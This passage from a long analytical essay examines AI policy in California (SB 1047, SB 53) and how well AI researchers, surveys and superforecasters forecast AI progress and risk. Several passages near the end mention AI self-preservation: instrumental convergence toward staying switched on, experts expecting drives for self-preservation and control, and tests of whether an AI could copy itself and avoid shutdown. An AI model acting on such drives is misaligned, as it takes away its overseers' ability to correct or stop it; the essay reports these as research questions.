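Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He cited no individual scientist in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Like Li, he accepted that there were real risks but rejected the bill's approach to them.

He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning a study of how AI's abilities and risks were developing.

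Wiener replied, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true of a law aimed at the wrong models. But Newsom offered no evidence that smaller models were as dangerous, so his objection lacked the analysis he wanted from the bill. Wiener also said he would have welcomed the criticism while the text could still be changed.

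On the same day, less than eight weeks after Li's article against the bill, Newsom announced that she would help lead the state's work on "workable guardrails". The other two leaders were Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The release from Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), gave the leaders' posts and Li's nickname but did not mention her opposition to the bill. Newsom did not appoint Russell, who also taught at Berkeley, or any other prominent supporter of the bill.

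### How the experts treated evidence

The panel, which Li helped to lead, published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It drew most of its basic facts about the state of the science from the international report chaired by Bengio, Li's opponent.

California's panel divided risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, biased decisions and privacy violations had already done clear harm. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence was incomplete but growing, and some experts expected such harms within months while others thought they were decades away. The panel responded by recommending measures that would produce better evidence, rather than counting the experts on each side or averaging their opinions. These measures included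 published safety practices, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues also said that governments should not wait for observed harm, because models, simulations and historical cases count as evidence too. Nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode, they argued, to know that it would do extensive damage. Prediction can be excellent evidence when it rests on a good theory, as physicists' predictions about the bomb did, but nobody has such a theory of how a very capable AI would behave.

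The panel's update on the period since the veto is the closest the report comes to the analysis Newsom had asked for. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. Much of this evidence came from the companies, which is partly why the panel wanted outsiders to check it.

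The panel's conclusion about thresholds was in some tension with what Li and Newsom had written in 2024. Li had called the $100 million threshold arbitrary, but the report she co-led describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends updating them as the technology changes.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a successor, SB 53, early in 2025, and Tech Policy Press reports that he was already watching the panel's work. In July he announced amendments to write the panel's recommendations into the bill, according to Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

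SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

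These duties follow the report, but SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The panel may therefore have helped mainly by making these provisions acceptable, since one of its leaders had publicly opposed SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li and her co-leaders said the law moved towards their principle of "trust but verify". Russell had urged Newsom to sign it. People from both camps could support publishing safety plans without agreeing on the chance of catastrophe.

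The panel had much less influence over how strict the law would be. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators had dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press found that the final protections were weaker than those in SB 1047 or the panel's recommendations. Its comparison table overstates this by showing no protection before harm occurs, because the law protects safety staff who reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger.

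### Did Newsom pick experts to suit his decision?

The timing makes this suspicion reasonable. Newsom rejected the bill and appointed Li, one of its best-known critics, on the same day, and his objection to the size threshold resembled hers. Ng thanked Li and her Stanford institute for having "connected with politicians" during the campaign, but did not name them.

The panel's conclusions are the best evidence that Newsom did not choose experts to tell him that a law like SB 1047 was unnecessary. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the draft's principles closely echoed that bill, which he had vetoed. Bengio and Lessig reviewed the draft, and the panel invited wider comments and published a summary of them. Newsom's office also described the appointments as building on a partnership that dated from his 2023 executive order, before SB 1047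 existed. That makes it less likely that he chose Li because of her article, but it suggests that he turned to people he already knew.

Newsom may have wanted a lighter law and a year's delay, and he got both. SB 53 still relies on a size threshold, the feature he had criticised most in 2024, and adds a revenue test that limits its main duties to fewer companies. The panel may have persuaded him that thresholds were necessary, or he may have minded them less in a law about disclosure than in one about liability. Or the threshold may never have been his main reason for the veto.

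The panel's work fits the more generous reading, that California moved from comparing experts' reputations to weighing evidence, but what came before and after fits it less well. Newsom chose the panel's leaders by reputation and gave no selection criteria in his announcement. After the panel reported, legislators settled the penalties and audits by bargaining, mostly out of public view. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name the people involved.

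## Did AI researchers as a group forecast AI progress well?

Critics and admirers of an individual scientist, such as Hinton or LeCun, can pick the predictions that support their view. Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem because they record what hundreds or thousands of people with similar credentials, usually a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, expected before anyone knew the outcome.

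### Who answered the surveys

The survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had looser criteria for choosing respondents. In 2012 and 2013, while Bostrom was working on *Superintelligence*, he and Müller sent a questionnaire to 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. The four groups surveyed were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

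Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most cited authors. They published means rather than medians for the chance that such a machine would lead to an existential catastrophe. The mean was 18% overall and 8% among the most cited authors.

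The overall figures depend heavily on the Oxford conferences, where 65% of participants replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association. Conference participants therefore supplied about 42% of the answers, and they gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 24%. They had chosen to attend a meeting on a goal that few AI researchers then pursued directly. By contrast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then responded, too few to show what the rest thought.

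Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led three larger surveys with a clearer rule for who counted as an expert. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to researchers with papers at two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) went to researchers with papers at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which added three more conferences and a journal, and offered $50 for a reply.

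These surveys defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents instead estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of AI doing all tasks | 50% chance of AI doing all occupations | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
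|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The survey gave human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The dates are not simply the middle researcher's answer. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The survey team fitted a curve to them, $F_i(t)$, for person *i*'s probability that the machine is feasible by year *t*, and then averaged the curves of all *n* people:

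$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

At least 79% of the researchers invited to each survey did not respond, so the results could be skewed if people with strong views were more likely to reply. The teams kept the subject vague in the invitations to reduce this risk, and they found no large bias in the traits they could check. Open Philanthropy, which wanted more work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Its funding seems unlikely to have changed the answers of 2,778 people, though a funder's interests can affect which questions get asked.

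### What the researchers got right and wrong

Nobody can score the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence yet. But respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, with between 24 and 52 people answering for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Two people later graded all 32 forecasts. Levermore (2023), then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, gave a year for each task achieved by the time he wrote in 2023. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran a similar survey in 2019, had already dated two of these achievements. In mathematics, The Decoder more recently reported in *OpenAI shifts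 the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946.

| Task | 2016 forecast (50% chance) | Date achieved | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | July 2019 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | Alexander |
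| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2024 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023 (disputed) | Alexander; unmet in February 2023 for Levermore |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | March 2020 (disputed) | Zhang and colleagues; unmet in 2023 for Alexander and Levermore |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: not by 2023 | Alexander, Levermore |
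| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Late: not by 2023 | Alexander, Levermore |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | 2022 | Late: not by 2023 | Alexander, Levermore |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Partly, by May 2026 | The Decoder |

Alexander called the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling". By his count, the researchers had been too early on six tasks, too late on six, and exactly right that AI would write good history essays in 2023. But he used only the answers of researchers who had named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing each task. Others had given probabilities for fixed years. When their answers are included, the forecast for essays is 2026, about three years late.

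Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected AI to achieve about nine of the tasks by the time of the 2023 check, and he judged that it had achieved ten, so they were about right on the overall pace. This is a fairer test than the dates of the achieved tasks in the table, most of which came sooner than forecast. Those dates don't show that the researchers were too cautious, because a task forecast for 2026 could already have come early by 2023 but couldn't yet be late.

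The researchers did less well at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their forecasts. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for every task would score 0.25. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest.

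Beating shuffled forecasts is easy, because shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. A forecaster who expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved, as the researchers did, but had no idea which, would have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore thought his rounding had made the researchers' score 5% to 10% worse than it should be, so they probably knew a little about which tasks would come first, but not much.

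AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was in mathematics. Even in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, they thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Less than three years later, AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that was not on the Millennium list but had been open since 1946. In 2016, researchers had forecast a task that was harder in one respect, since AI also had to think up the theorems and do so routinely. They gave 2059 as the date, which few people would now give for that task.

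### The same questions in 2022

The 2022 survey repeated the 32 questions, and the answers were much worse. According to Alexander, researchers thought AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after it had beaten top professionals. They also expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had been doing so since 2021.

Perhaps the researchers assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about things that had already happened. That doesn't excuse their forecasts for five other tasks, which they expected to take between four and ten years but which ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed.

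Writing in 2023, Alexander counted nine tasks that AI could do earlier than researchers had forecast in 2022, and none that came later. He couldn't have found any late ones, because the earliest forecast was for 2024. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, and the timing of his check can't explain that.

Alexander's explanation is that many researchers had no worked-out view and gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable, such as a few for an easy task, five to ten for a middling one and decades for a hard one. Someone who always answers "six years" will be right about a 2022 event if asked in 2016, but six years off if asked in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years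 away. If Alexander is right, the good result of 2016 was partly luck.

### How the wording moved the answer by decades

The 2016 and 2023 surveys deliberately asked for the same information in different ways. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Both questions ask for points on the same probability curve, so the two groups should have given similar answers if their opinions were settled.

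The way the question was asked also changed forecasts for specific tasks. In 2016, researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of producing a song good enough for the American top 40 said in ten years, while those asked how likely this was within ten years said 27.5%.

Asking about occupations rather than tasks made a larger difference. In 2023 the researchers expected machines to outdo people at all tasks by 2047 and at all occupations by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years. They suggest that people may have been more cautious after first thinking about surgeons and lorry drivers, or that some took the question to be about when employers would adopt the machines. The gap may also have arisen partly because only the question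 about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues averaged everybody's curves and got a 2016 forecast of about 2025 for Atari games. Zhang and colleagues used the same answers but took the median of the numbers that describe each curve's shape, and got late 2033.

A newspaper could therefore report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people in 2047, or that they expect it in 2116, and cite the same survey correctly. A legislator's adviser who saw only one figure could not tell from it that the other existed.

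### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and their date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Over the previous six years, the forecast date for all tasks had moved by only one year.

The 2023 survey's wider range of conferences doesn't seem to explain the 13-year shift, since researchers who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It is reasonable to revise a forecast a lot after learning something important, but GPT-3 was already two years old in the summer of 2022, and researchers who published at these conferences should have been among the first to see where it was leading. If a product launch could change their forecast that much, they had not made much use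 of what they already knew when they made the earlier one.

The researchers never claimed much precision. In 2023 they gave a 10% chance that AI would do all tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and individual researchers disagreed widely. Compared with that spread, 13 years is not a large change. Quoting the middle date alone makes the forecast look more precise than it was.

The forecasts for particular tasks changed less. On average they moved one year closer, though most were only about five to ten years away and so could not move as far. Eleven of the 32 moved further off, even though AI had plainly advanced that year.

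### What they said about extinction

The New York Times and The Economist cited the 2022 survey, in which 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome and a quarter put the chance at zero. The median was 5% in all three of Grace's surveys, but Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% when they asked a similar question in 2019.

In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5%. That stability doesn't necessarily mean respondents had thought the question through. A separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. No one could consistently believe both figures, since losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the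 danger easier to imagine.

In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they saw examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to small numbers, so their estimates might vary less, but none of these surveys tested this.

The 5% figure is therefore good evidence that many published researchers did not dismiss the danger, which contradicts any claim made to legislators that only cranks and salespeople worried about it. But the figure does little to establish that the true risk is about 5%.

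### How many knew the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether AI experts knew the ideas behind warnings about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. A few participants were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported his study.

One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. It is central to the argument that AI poses an existential risk, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. (Field's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental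 convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents were also unfamiliar with some standard machine learning, as 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a common statistical tool, or knew only the name.

This supports what Karnofsky's friends had told him years earlier, that most AI researchers had not rejected the case for existential risk but had never looked at it closely. Field also found that people who knew the ideas were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

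But familiarity may itself be a result of agreement. A researcher who finds the idea of a dangerous AI plausible will read more about it than one who finds it silly. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility about their 2023 results, in which people who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median probability of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. The safety researchers in Field's sample add to the problem, since they know the terms and worry about the risk as part of their job.

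In a small experiment within his survey, Field gave each person one of four short texts at random, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's text should have worried readers more than the article did. But opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A short extract gives readers little information, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result is more consistent with prior agreement than with ignorance.

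Half of the respondents to Field's survey agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, including some who did not know the term for this idea. 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### What a publication record predicted

In 2016, neither how often AI researchers' work had been cited nor how long they had been in the field predicted when they expected high-level machine intelligence, but where they had taken their first degree did. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A legislator therefore could not have judged from a witness's citation count whether the witness's forecast was typical.

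*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) found that experts in AI and robotics typically expected human-level performance decades later than non-experts did. Given AI's progress since then in writing, coding and mathematics, this looks more like a shared tendency among the experts to expect too little than the better judgement many people at the time would have seen in it. It is too early to say whose dates were closer.

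In 2016, published machine learning researchers gave a sensible estimate of how many of 32 tasks AI would manage within about six years, but they were poor at predicting which ones. By 2022, some published researchers did not know what AI could already do. It is harder to say whether the researchers' knowledge helped them forecast at all, because the surveys did not ask a comparable group of outsiders about the 32 tasks.

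## Did a forecasting track record go with accuracy about AI?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions about AI. The superforecasters were outsiders to the field who had predicted other kinds of events unusually well. The idea that a legislator might do better to listen to them than to a professor comes largely from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about twenty years scoring political experts' predictions.

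### Tetlock's pundits

As Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock had each expert rate three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. An expert who rated these outcomes 2, 5 and 3 had in effect given them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, which Tetlock could score after the election.

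Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 people, according to Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*. Doctorates, policymaking experience, access to classified information and political leaning made no difference to accuracy. Economists and political scientists did no better than journalists. Fame was the best predictor of accuracy, and the pundits the media celebrated more made worse predictions.

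A certain way of thinking helped forecasters. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock borrows Isaiah Berlin's distinction between foxes, who know many little things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. The foxes, who drew on several traditions and tolerated ambiguity, gave more realistic odds than the hedgehogs, who worked within a single tradition.

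Fame and style of thinking were fairly loosely linked. In a passage that Stafforini quotes in *balance foxes and hedgehogs*, Tetlock reports a correlation of 0.28 between staying out of the limelight and arguing "on the one hand" and "on the other". The two therefore share only about 8% of their variation (the square of the correlation), so a legislator who ruled out every famous expert would lose plenty of balanced ones. Tetlock thought that overconfident experts were more quotable and also sought more attention. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he advised experts who want media attention not to be diffident, which fits what British reporters said about how they chose sources.

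Tetlock's study weakened the case for choosing experts by credentials or fame, but a legislator can't easily tell a fox from a hedgehog at a hearing. Track records from a later forecasting tournament were easier to check. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015, and Tetlock and his colleagues selected the most accurate participants as superforecasters.

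Choosing forecasters by their past results will pick out some who were only lucky. But luck wouldn't explain why superforecasters stayed accurate for several years in research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites. Based on figures in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score about a quarter lower than those of regular forecasters (lower is better). According to the publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, superforecasters also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

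This is close to the kind of track record Goldman put most hope in. But superforecasters earned it mainly on geopolitical and economic questions with answers due within a year or two, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that skill in one subject does not necessarily transfer to another.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

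In the first of four stages, everyone made forecasts alone. They then discussed them online in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers paired each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated and forecast again. Participants had a last chance to revise before forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

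The institute could reward accuracy on questions with answers due by 2030, but participants could not be expected to wait until 2100 for a bonus. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, explains that it used reciprocal scoring for later dates. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored highest. There were also prizes for good written explanations. Reciprocal scores are somewhat related to accuracy on short-range questions, but they also depend on how well participants know one another. Superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

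The median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were seeking support for their existing beliefs and ran little risk of being embarrassed by events. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future,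 and overestimated how worried other people were. But the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts either, and a low forecast for 2100 carries as little risk of embarrassment as a high one.

Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the format wasn't designed for working through deep disagreements, and that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. He was replying to another participant's complaint about the opposite camp.

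The experts in the tournament were also an unusual group. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks...”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may therefore reflect membership of the effective altruism community as much as knowledge of AI.

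### Four results on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

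| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Domain experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The Brier scores treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event that happened. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. Both groups did much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

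The experts' lead is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Because all four events happened, whoever gave the higher probability was bound to score better, and forecasting 100% every time would have earned a perfect score of zero. Four results are also very few. The experts thought Olympiad gold 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so that result favours them by 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But if all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, they amount to little more than one result, which favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

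Other contests had similar results, which makes luck a less likely explanation. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, ran a contest to forecast AI's test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind missed by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The most realistic forecasts came from Steinhardt and from users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. However, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that Metaculus users also underestimated AI's test scores.

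The 2022 participants' written explanations, collected by Hadshar, offer a possible reason. One team wrote that its main disagreement arose because some people projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others projected from about 75 years in which optimists had repeatedly been wrong about AI. Starting from the long record is standard good practice in forecasting and would have worked well for most of those 75 years.

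Forecasters also misjudged how fast spending on AI training would grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Anyone who expected spending to grow so slowly would also expect slower AI progress.

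Forecasts over shorter periods have since been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts of 2025 test scores with the actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. Forecasts for a cybersecurity test were 20 points too low. These forecasters were predicting about a year ahead and had already seen ChatGPT, so their results don't show that the forecasters of 2022 could have done as well.

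### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. On clean energy, both groups expected too much progress, and experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

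The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or they may have been enthusiasts whose field happened to advance quickly. Four related questions are too few to show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that a superforecaster's habit of expecting slow change, which helps on most questions, is a handicap in a field that is changing quickly.

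Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and on such questions a forecaster who departs from the trend usually adds error. The no-change rule would have done very badly at forecasting AI's test scores.

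Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose five people had predicted hydrogen prices of $3, $5, $7, $9 and $12 (these guesses are invented). The true price was $7.50, so they would have missed by $2.70 on average, but their median of $7 would have missed by only 50 cents. Medians help much less when everyone errs in the same direction. If the five had guessed $3, $4, $5, $5 and $6, their average miss would have been $2.90 and the median's $2.50. The 2022 AI forecasts were closer to the second case. Even with medians, the tournament's participants did not beat the rule that extended trends.

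### Accuracy said little about risk

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well also held distinctive views on extinction, but so far they have found no such link. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

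A weak link could still exist, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and rough measurement pulls any correlation towards zero. But the evidence doesn't yet show that accurate people tend to give low figures for extinction, so this is no reason to trust the superforecasters' low figure more. The experts' better forecasts of AI's test scores don't support their 3% figure either.

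Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict other participants' answers, had earlier seemed to support the low estimates. In both groups, the highest scorers were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But Metaculus users, who also had a good forecasting record, put the risk at 1.9%, five times the figure from the tournament's superforecasters as a whole, so a legislator who decided to trust people with good track records would still have had to choose between differing estimates.

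Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such contests are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

### Eight weeks looking for a decisive question

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were worried about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and others in effective altruism suggested the specialists, who were therefore not a cross-section of AI researchers.

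At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

The two sides failed to agree even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

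A crux has to satisfy a simple equation. If Q is the event in question and C is a catastrophe, then

$$P(C) = P(Q)\,P(C \mid Q) + P(\text{not } Q)\,P(C \mid \text{not } Q)$$

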